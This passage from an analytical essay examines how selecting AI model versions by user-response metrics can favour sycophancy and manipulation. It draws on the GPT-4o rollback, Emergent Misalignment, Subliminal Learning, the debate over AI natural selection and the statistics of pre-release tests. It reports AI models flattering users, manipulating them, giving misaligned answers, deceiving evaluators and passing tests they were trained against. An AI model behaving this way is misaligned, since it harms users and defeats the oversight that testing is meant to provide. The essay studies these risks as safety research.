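The argument is most convincing for customers who pay for a product, can judge it and can easily leave. It is much less convincing when the metric rises but customers are no happier, as happened after the manipulative goodbyes. Cowen may also be too quick to dismiss the parallel with mate choice. Mate choice is troublesome because the trait and the preference for it can spread together. Something similar would happen if a flattering version made people want more flattery from the next one.

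In a three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where approval could do harm. People kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and more understanding than the others, and their sense that it understood them grew faster than it did with the neutral chatbot. This is some evidence that people did not learn to distrust approval.

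By the end, they were almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the researchers didn't test whether it made anyone choose a more flattering chatbot later. But this kind of change would strengthen the preference Cowen considers harmless.

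About 16 per cent of the participants given chatbots dropped out, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of chatbot. This is weak evidence about customers, because the researchers paid participants for their time and gave them a $10 bonus for finishing. Someone who tolerates a chatbot for three paid weeks might still cancel a subscription to it after six months.

There is some evidence that users turn against manipulation when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because the agreement seemed inauthentic. Cheng and colleagues found a similar but barely statistically significant effect, in which a warm, casual style reduced the sycophantic reply's advantage in perceived integrity.

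Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of answers in 11 scenarios, with one manipulative answer in each pair. Participants readily objected to false authority, intrusive questions and agreement without reasons. They often missed flattery and politeness, which looked like normal chatbot behaviour. Most resisted the manipulation they recognised, but some accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Shi and colleagues also cite an older finding that mildly manipulative website designs more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service, whereas aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

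Cowen is therefore probably right about crude manipulation, at least where the company measures whether customers stay. But customers can't easily punish manipulation they don't recognise, and covert manipulation is designed or selected to go unrecognised.

### GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company releasing a sycophantic version because users liked it. The sycophancy itself came from training. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

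Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train models, offers a likely explanation in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). He thinks OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up clicks, and that this reward was too easy to exploit. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who asks the question also judges the answer. Thumbs-up clicks and A/B test responses both come from the people who ask the questions, so the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the sycophancy that training had produced.

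The engineers had made many candidate versions with slightly different recipes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that the company kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and tested them on users. One that staff called HH did best. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly. It had no measurements to support this, because OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh the team's impressions against good evaluation scores and A/B results, and it released HH.

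The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI hasn't described the candidates that HH beat, so it's unclear how much choosing HH over them added to the sycophancy. If the engineers trained all of them on the thumbs-up signal, any winner might have flattered people. The A/B test had a clearer effect on the decision to release. OpenAI says it launched the model because of positive signals from users who had tried it. Without those signals, it would have had much less reason to override the testers' objections. User metrics therefore contributed to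 the release of a model with a trait that training had produced and testers had noticed.

Users punished HH by complaining about it in public. Those in the A/B test had liked it, and neither OpenAI's account nor the New York Times's mentions a fall in usage after the release. A version with less conspicuous behaviour might not have been withdrawn.

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. When a company chooses among whole versions, even a known fault can survive if the rest of the version is good enough.

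The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was public for only a few days, so it can account for only a small part of that year's worrying conversations. The reporters also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish whether heavy use led to worse outcomes or the reverse, but it is a reason to doubt that more use means a better product.

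In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This would help if flattery pleases people at first and annoys them later. But whether users return daily is already a longer-term measure than a click on a single answer, and HH did well on both.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and better at responding to people in distress. Some users found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* describes them making the same complaint in a Reddit question session. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

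In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Customers could by then choose a friendlier personality. Not all of the demand for a friendlier version was demand for sycophancy, since people can miss a warm manner without wanting bad advice. But a company that wants both safety and daily use will find it hard to reduce one without affecting the other.

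Lambert attributes ChatGPT's flattery to a training and evaluation error, not a deliberate choice by OpenAI. He reports that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about retention. According to the New York Times, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team by April 2025. Both can be true, because training a model and deciding whether to release it are different people's jobs. The candidate with the best return rate may be released even if the engineers who trained it never thought about retention.

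### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in the same month. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models that Meta had entered on Chatbot Arena before the release, where the selection metric was again user preference. Meta's launch announcement quoted a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, one of the new models. Meta had optimised this version for conversation. The Maverick that people could download was a different model, and it ranked far lower when the site's organisers added it.

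The experimental version got its conversational manner from training. Private testing then let Meta see which entry voters liked best and publish only that score. Luck can account for part of the top entry's advantage, since even two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received different scores.

None of this is evidence that the winning entry manipulated anyone. The votes in *From Preference Data to Personalization* favoured validation only slightly, and a vote on a short exchange can't reward a habit that makes people dependent over several weeks. Meta's choice also had a limited effect on users, because the traits that won votes reached them only if the released model had those traits too. The choice mainly changed a published score, whereas OpenAI gave HH to all ChatGPT users.

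## Where differences between versions come from and what successors inherit

Engineers at OpenAI chose every change that went into HH, but by the company's account nobody intended the flattery. This is a problem for the premise that engineers design the differences between versions and so leave selection little variation to act on. The premise does have careful defenders, who developed it in a dispute over whether competition between companies will breed AI systems that serve themselves at people's expense, a larger danger than flattery.

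### The dispute over natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection among AI systems will probably favour selfish ones. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. A cuckoo is selfish in this sense when it lays its eggs in other birds' nests. He argues that the AI industry meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Systems vary because companies and armies want different ones for different jobs. Traits persist because developers copy, customise or imitate earlier systems. Systems that are useful, or only appear useful, spread further than others.

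In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous ones tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options and will sometimes win business that the first kind loses, and rivals then copy it. Hendrycks thinks such competition will weaken safety measures, though he says strong enough coordination between companies and countries could prevent this.

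Hendrycks also argues that traits persist when a company trains a model from scratch, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. That makes the condition of inheritance very easy to meet. But we can infer little from this about how far a trait will shift, because that depends on how much each successor keeps.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats processes as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In a strongly Darwinian population, members copy themselves accurately but not perfectly, and small changes in them usually make small differences to their success, so the population can improve step by step. Success also depends more on the members' own features than on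 luck. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large changes and sometimes redesign a system completely. They also borrow ideas from competitors, so a model's features don't come only from its predecessors.

Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on foresight, which enters when engineers predict which changes will help and when people decide which results to keep. They consider the second more important, because a breeder who knows what he wants can get it even from random variation. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as lions do, yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, mostly by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and they think AI systems qualify. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They add that a domesticated population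 can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs.

This is a good argument against expecting ordinary product development to produce systems that fight for survival. It is weaker against manipulation, because it works best when the breeder can see the trait. Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's intermediate case of unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without meaning to change the breed. A company that ships the version with the best return rate is in much the same position. It controls every copy of the model and still may not know which behaviour it has favoured. Boudry and Friederich concede that breeders who knew no genetics sometimes had nasty surprises, such as potatoes that turned poisonous, and that engineers who can't follow the inner workings of their models are in a similar position. They deny that this makes selfishness likely, but selection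 can produce a harmful trait without producing selfishness, as it did in the potatoes.

### Breeding and uncontrolled reproduction

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control. Their most serious warnings concern programs that copy themselves without permission. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say it will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Version selection is clearly a breeder scenario, since a company's staff make, install and delete every version.

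Müller and colleagues think breeding can go wrong too. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, contrasts AI with livestock. Farmers selected for traits that left their control over the animals intact, whereas developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape control. A metric based on user response makes this problem more direct because a manipulative model, unlike livestock, can persuade the people whose responses decide whether it is kept.

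Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades without making them harder to control. Müller and colleagues had also objected that even if AI companies select for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement. Boudry agrees that this may do harm, but says that humans are still breeding for something they value, and compares it with tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He is right that this does not resemble an escaped virus. But although the comparison helps assign blame, it gives no reason to expect less manipulation. It also depends on the breeder wanting the harmful trait, whereas OpenAI wanted users to return and flattery was one way to achieve that.

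In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that testers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry answered the same month in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs in the same way for thousands of years. He also claimed that a deployed language model's success at deceiving people has no effect on its future propagation.

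This last claim is true of a model in a single conversation, where it gains nothing by lying, but it is doubtful for a version. HH reached the public partly because people in the A/B test came back more often, and GPT-4o returned to ChatGPT in August 2025 because users were attached to it. If flattery contributed to either result, that version's success did depend on how it influenced people. Boudry's main point still holds, because it doesn't follow that any model wants to survive, but manipulation as defined here doesn't require a model to want that.

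### What selection does and what design does

The Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, separates the effect of selection from everything else. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* derives it in the form

change in the average of z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average change between parents and offspring

where z is the trait, f is fitness, f̄ is average fitness and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when fitter individuals tend to have more of the trait. The last term counts each parent in proportion to its offspring. A company that installs one winner has only one parent, so the equation becomes

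change = (winner − average candidate) + (average next candidate − winner)

The first bracket represents selection. The second covers whatever engineers do next, including any failure to pass on the winner's traits. Neither bracket requires the differences between versions to be random.

In the earlier illustration, the average candidate flattered users in 10 per cent of answers and the winner typically did so in 10.4 per cent. If the next candidates fully inherited the winner's rate and nothing else changed, they would average 10.4 per cent. If the engineers then tuned them for approval and accidentally added half a percentage point of flattery, they would average 10.9 per cent. If the engineers instead measured flattery and trained it down by three points, they would average 7.4 per cent. That reduction would undo more than seven rounds of selection at 0.4 points per round.

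Engineers can therefore have a much larger effect than selection, as defenders of the designed-differences premise argue. Whether this is reassuring depends on how the engineers' changes affect traits nobody was working on.

### Side effects of designed changes

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on such side effects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. The data contained nothing about how to treat people in general. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what to do when bored.

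On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user's request gave an innocent reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. So the effect depended on the assistant harming users by giving them insecure code they hadn't asked for. Training on this one kind of harmful conduct made other kinds more likely.

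The experiment undermines the idea that a change to a model affects only what its designer had in mind. A model's behaviours are linked, and engineers inherit most of those links from pretraining without choosing them or knowing what they are. But the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates make a model manipulative. No company would knowingly release a version trained on sabotaged code, the effect was weaker in most of the open models the researchers tried, and they weren't studying flattery or return visits.

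Ordinary changes could have milder side effects of the same sort. Rewarding warmth may also make a model agree with users more, and rewarding confident answers may make it admit ignorance less often. The size of these side effects determines how much the candidate versions differ in manipulation, and selection can act only on those differences.

### Differences that matter to the metric

If model versions differed only at random, selection on user response would be rather weak. Most random changes to a working model's weights would do nothing useful or would damage it, and few would make it better at flattering people. Selection requires candidates that differ in ways that affect the metric, and engineers trying to raise the metric create those differences.

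In the earlier example, the candidates' flattery rates had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, r was 0.3 and the test's reliability was 0.5. Suppose the engineers experiment with tone, praise and follow-up questions because these seem to please users, and the standard deviation of flattery doubles to 4 points while the other differences stay the same. Flattery then explains more of the variation in return rates, and r rises to about 0.53. Choosing the best of four candidates would raise flattery by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 before.

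The increase is nearly fourfold because the covariance between flattery and the return rate depends on the square of the spread in flattery. It falls short of fourfold because the return rate now varies more. The company has tested no more candidates than before and has asked nobody to make the model manipulative.

Aiming for approval can also raise flattery in every candidate, as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal may have done. That part of the rise comes from training, so it belongs in the second bracket. Aiming for approval therefore increases selection's share of the problem only when teams try different ways of winning it or pursue it to different degrees.

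*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models a more extreme case of directed variation, in which programs design their successors. A program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deceiving its evaluators. These contributions vary independently, so a program that deceives well is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors.

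If fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that goes on copying itself unchanged, average capability and average deception both approach the highest levels that the lineages can reach. These copies keep a successful design from disappearing when its other descendants are worse. Without the copying condition or a similar one, even fitness might not rise.

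The proof shows that selection can favour deception when no variation is random. But it leaves out the people at a company who would make this outcome unlikely by noticing the deception and redesigning the programs. It also assumes that deception never makes a program less capable, and its result concerns what happens after unlimited time. The paper's more modest advice is easier to apply to version selection. It recommends judging systems by objective tasks where possible, because evaluators who rely on their own impressions reward whatever impresses them. A model could still cheat on an objective task, but charming the evaluator would not help it.

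### Removing a known trait

An engineer who can identify an unwanted trait can change the training data, penalise the behaviour or rewrite the system prompt, whereas dog breeders had to choose among the puppies they got. The insecure-code experiment suggests that the correction can be small. Adding an innocent reason to the users' requests prevented the broad effect, even though the code stayed the same.

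Boudry writes that when researchers find something that looks like deception, laboratories already retrain their models and select against it in later releases. He and Friederich argue that selfishness could build up gradually only if designers failed to respond effectively at every stage, and they know of no convincing reason to expect that. Their argument is persuasive for traits that people can easily notice. For example, repeated selection for slightly more flattery would eventually produce another case as obvious as the soggy cereal cafe.

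Boudry and Friederich support their optimism with the history of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and crashes ruin reputations. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison depends on people recognising the failure. A plane crash is obvious, but someone whose chatbot has encouraged a bad decision may still give it a high rating.

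Removing a trait can also displease users, as OpenAI found with GPT-5. A designer therefore needs to know about the trait, be able to measure it, and be willing to accept a somewhat less favorable response from users. The first two depend partly on testing, but the third is a business decision that better engineering can't guarantee.

### What passes from one version to the next

A company can build a successor in several ways, which differ greatly in how much of the old version they preserve. In its account of its April 2025 mistake, OpenAI says it usually takes a pretrained base model, fine-tunes it on good answers written by people or existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. A new version made this way starts from a base model rather than the last version's finished weights. It may still learn from that version's answers, and the same reward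 signals may push it towards the same habits.

| What the company reuses | What it can carry | New post-training on the same base model | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Tendencies learned in pretraining | Stays | Goes |
| Weights after post-training | Nearly all of the old version's behaviour | Stays only if engineers continue from them | Goes |
| Example answers and user ratings | The style that writers and users favoured | Can stay | Can stay |
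| Reward models | A learned preference for that style | Can stay | Can stay |
| Older models' answers | The older models' manner | Can stay | Can stay |
| Metrics, prompts and habits of the team | The company's idea of a good answer | Usually stays | Usually stays |

A model trained from scratch can still inherit traits from earlier versions. New base weights remove whatever was particular to the old ones, but engineers seldom throw away a good dataset or a reward model that seems to work. If users' thumbs-up ratings favoured flattery, a model that shares no weights with GPT-4o could learn to flatter from those ratings. The team's habits are even harder to reset, because people who have learned that a certain tone does well in A/B tests will probably try it again.

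The table's last row shows why inheritance is hard to estimate. Suppose five successive versions flatter users in 12 per cent of answers. Each may have inherited the habit from the one before, or each may have started without it and acquired it again from the same reward signal. These cases look identical from outside, but selection can add a little to the habit each round only if it is inherited. If the reward signal recreates it each time, it returns to the same level and doesn't build up. The sycophancy of both GG and HH therefore doesn't establish a high value of h, the share of a change that successors keep.

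Users also help preserve a version's manner, because they get used to it, write their prompts around it and complain when it disappears. The reaction to GPT-5 gave OpenAI a commercial reason to deliberately copy some of GPT-4o's friendliness. A company can copy a trait this way without reusing the old model's weights or data, as long as someone there knows what customers liked.

A version can also inherit traits from competitors' models. Boudry and Friederich point out that traits pass between lineages of technology, which makes AI's family tree more tangled than an animal's, and they think this weakens the Darwinian account. Borrowing would make it harder to trace a trait to one company's choices, but it could also spread a successful style across the industry, and so to users, faster than any one company could through its own releases. Hendrycks gives the example of companies that copied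 TikTok's short, addictive clips.

### Traits carried in unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where engineers can't control what a new model inherits by filtering the old model's answers before training on them. Such filtering might mean deleting the flattery from a flattering model's answers and training on the rest.

Researchers gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt saying that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then trained a copy of the original model, without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal in various ways, the copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. Copies trained on numbers from a model without the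 owl prompt showed no such rise.

A harmful trait passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code, as in the experiments by Betley and colleagues. Although Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, the student gave misaligned answers to open questions nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

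The numbers contain no message about owls that a reader could find. The explanation lies in the weights that the teacher and student have in common. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and suppose that learning the trait moves the teacher's weights a small distance ε in the direction d. The student then takes one small training step to make its output on some input more like the teacher's. If the training score is squared error, that step is approximately

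Δ = αε JᵀJd

where α is the size of the learning step and J records how the output changes when each weight changes slightly. The student's movement in the teacher's direction is therefore

d · Δ = αε |Jd|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher on it moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was along that direction. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this for a single small step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the proof explains why the effect is possible but doesn't predict its size.

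The argument depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, d describes changes to another model's weights and need not correspond to the same trait in the student. The experimental results are consistent with this. Transmission generally failed when the teacher and student had different base models, but it worked between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point even though OpenAI released them as separate models. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training on them, didn't transmit the trait.

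For version selection, the finding matters most within one family of models. If engineers train an update on a successful version's answers, starting from the same base model, filtering out visible flattery may not remove all of the tendency behind it. However, the student models in the experiments trained only on one teacher's answers. A company mixes data from many sources and then applies reinforcement learning, which could weaken or reverse the effect. Nobody has measured how much of a preference for flattering users would survive this training.

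Switching to an unrelated base model should close this hidden route, but a student model could still learn flattery that is visible in the old model's answers.

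## Whether testing before release removes manipulative versions

A company that can't tell what a new version has inherited can still test it before release. If the company rejects versions that manipulate people, testing becomes a second selection step, which opposes selection for user preference whenever users prefer manipulative versions. The outcome depends on how accurately each step measures what it selects for.

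Suppose a developer has eight candidates, discards the four that score worst on a test of manipulation, and releases whichever of the rest has the best return rate. If test scores correlate at 0.5 with actual manipulation, the four survivors are on average about 0.36 standard deviations less manipulative than the original eight. Choosing among them by return rate, with r at 0.3 and a reliability of 0.5 as before, raises manipulation by a little under 0.2 standard deviations, so the released version is slightly less manipulative than the average candidate. If test scores correlate at only 0.1 with manipulation, the released version is about 0.15 standard deviations more manipulative than the average candidate. The two steps cancel out when test scores correlate with manipulation at just under 0.3.

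So even a mediocre test can offset a mild preference among users, but only if the company runs the test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released HH.

### How much a pass should reassure

For a trait that a candidate either has or lacks, the useful number is the chance that a candidate which passes the test is free of the trait. Take a worrying case, in which only 10 per cent of candidates are aligned, meaning that they do what their developers intend whether or not anyone is checking. The test passes 90 per cent of aligned candidates and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 candidates, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A candidate that passes is therefore aligned with a probability of 50 per cent. In general,

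odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate if aligned) / (pass rate if misaligned)

which here is 1:9 multiplied by 9, or even odds.

With a lower base rate and a weaker test, a candidate that passes is still unlikely to be aligned. If 1 per cent of candidates are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the odds that a candidate is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2 per cent.

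Both cases are more pessimistic than the one that matters most for manipulation in ordinary products. In that case, illustrated earlier, one candidate in ten had a strategy for exploiting vulnerable users, so 90 per cent did not. The table compares the three cases, using illustrative pass rates of 90 and 45 per cent for the second.

| Candidates without the fault | Pass rate without the fault | Pass rate with it | Chance that a passing candidate lacks it | Candidates tested per pass |
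|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 90% | 45% | 2% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 98.8% | 1.2 |

Several decent tests can be as effective as one very good test if their errors are independent. A second test as good as the first would raise the 50 per cent in the top row to 90. In the second row, it would take seven independent tests to get past 50 per cent. But real tests often miss the same things. If every test consists of short conversations, running more of them won't reveal a habit that appears only in long ones.

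### Choosing with a test and training against it

Developers can use a test in two ways. They can run it only after training and discard the models that fail, or they can add a penalty for failing it to the training score. A pass can mean very different things in the two cases.

Gradient training makes small changes to the weights that reduce the penalty. Suppose that for every misaligned model that fails the test, there is another with almost the same weights that is just as misaligned and passes. Training will probably find the second model because it is so close. Every candidate then passes, so passing is no evidence of alignment, and the chance that the released model is aligned goes back to 10 per cent. Rejecting a finished model, by contrast, does not change its weights. The developer starts again with a different recipe, which has the same 10 per cent chance of working as before, so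 the calculation that gave 50 per cent still holds.

This is a good argument for holding some tests back, but it doesn't show that training on a test is always worse. The odds that a passing model is aligned depend on the share of candidates that are aligned and on how well the test separates them from the rest, and training can change both. If training on the test raised the share of aligned candidates from 10 to 60 per cent but made the test worthless, the released model would be aligned 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the test were held back. Early training might do this if a model's values settle early and are hard to change later. Holding the test back is also expensive, since a developer would have to build between five and six models on average to get one that passes. A sensible developer would use the failures to work out which recipes are bad rather than keep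 drawing recipes at random.

The calculation also assumes that each candidate's chance of being aligned is independent of the others. Candidates from one company share data, methods and staff, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that every candidate is aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none is. If the first candidate passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50 per cent. If one candidate fails before another passes, the probability is 10 per cent, and if two fail first, it is about 1 per cent. A developer who keeps trying new candidates will eventually get a pass, so in this extreme case the released model is aligned only 10 per cent of the time overall. The number of rejected candidates is therefore important evidence about whether the released model is aligned, but companies rarely publish it.

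Flattery is easier to deal with than hidden misalignment because the flattering answer is itself the harm, not just a sign of another problem. A developer who trains a model to flatter less across a wide range of conversations has reduced the flattery users will experience. If the range is too narrow, the model may learn to be frank about business plans but still flatter users about their poems. The developer can check for this by training on one set of conversations and using another to choose between candidate models.

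### Using the same test many times

Even a test that is kept out of training can understate manipulation if a company uses it to pick the best of many candidates, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose a test consists of 1,000 conversations and 100 candidates all truly flatter users in 10 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring candidate will typically appear to flatter users in about 7.6 per cent. With ten candidates, the figure is about 8.5 per cent. The error grows slowly with the number of candidates, for the same reason that selection intensity does, and shrinks as the test gets longer.

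Older research on image recognition suggests that reusing a test does less damage than one might fear. By 2019 researchers had spent years comparing models on the same test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues gathered new pictures by the original procedure and tested the models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order, and those that did better on the old pictures had an even larger lead on the new ones. If years of selection had mainly exploited quirks of the old test, the later models should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to slightly harder pictures.

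In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues looked for the same problem in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors can submit many entries and see their scores on one part of the data, but the final ranking is based on a hidden part. Scores on the two parts mostly agreed.

Language models can also beat a test because the text they learn from may include the questions. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, although the leading models did about as well on both sets. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to have a bigger drop in score, which suggests that leaked questions were part of the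 cause.

All this evidence comes from tests with right answers, where doing well on the test is nearly the same as doing well in general. A test for manipulation is a weaker stand-in for what happens to real users over months, so selection could favor versions that pass the test but still manipulate users, even if it never favors versions that pass by chance. Meta's leaderboard score for Llama 4 is a similar case.

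### How developers test for manipulation

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed account of a developer's test for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It explains and extends the results in the model's published safety documents.

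Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third of them then read cards that argued for one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden instruction to steer them towards one side. In half of these conversations, the model also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other half, its instructions didn't mention those tactics and prohibited deceiving the participant or making up information. Afterwards, the participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

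Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). To measure propensity, they had another language model check each response in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of responses when the tested model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. The second figure shows that a model given a goal will sometimes use manipulative tactics even when told to be honest. It isn't the rate for everyday use, because the tested model still had a hidden goal.

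The extra tactics often made no difference to the outcome. On public policy, the model influenced people more than the cards did, but instructions to manipulate did not make it more effective. On investments, the instructions increased the share of people whose existing belief grew stronger, but not the share who changed sides or staked money. On supplements, the model was generally less persuasive, and without the instructions it strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other people or groups.

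These results make such a test harder to use for counter-selection. A company that rejected versions for using too many tactics would be penalising some tactics that don't work, and could end up with a version that uses fewer tactics but influences people just as much. Measuring efficacy avoids this problem, but efficacy includes honest persuasion, and a company would not want to reject a version for giving good reasons.

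The eight tactics also don't include flattery or hints that there is more to say, the two behaviours that the user studies give most reason to worry about. Each participant had only one conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings they didn't study. People in India responded differently from people in Britain and the United States on most measures, so a version that passes in one country may not be safe in another.

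The studies are also limited by their size, averaging roughly 370 people per condition. If a company compared two identical versions using groups of that size, and about half of the people changed their minds, the results would typically differ by 3 or 4 percentage points by chance. In an A/B test of return rates with 100,000 users per version, the chance difference would typically be only about 0.2 points. The A/B test, which could favour manipulation, can therefore detect much smaller differences than the pre-release test meant to remove it.

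An automated judge can narrow that gap. To distinguish a version that flatters in 10.4 per cent of answers from one that flatters in 10 per cent, a company would need about 45,000 judged answers from each, which a large developer can afford. But the judge has to detect flattery, and a judge with a style similar to the model's may classify flattering answers as normal.

Other developers focus their tests on other risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, has sections on dangerous requests, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, health advice, simulated users in mental distress, invented facts and obedience to restrictions. Two outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested the model's alignment. The section on deceiving users covers whether the model admits what went wrong in coding work and with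 a broken search tool. None of the headings on safety, health or alignment mentions sycophancy or manipulation, although a test for either could appear under another heading. The listed tests for deception mostly concern agents that do work for people, which reflects the incidents that have worried OpenAI most this year.

### A version that failed

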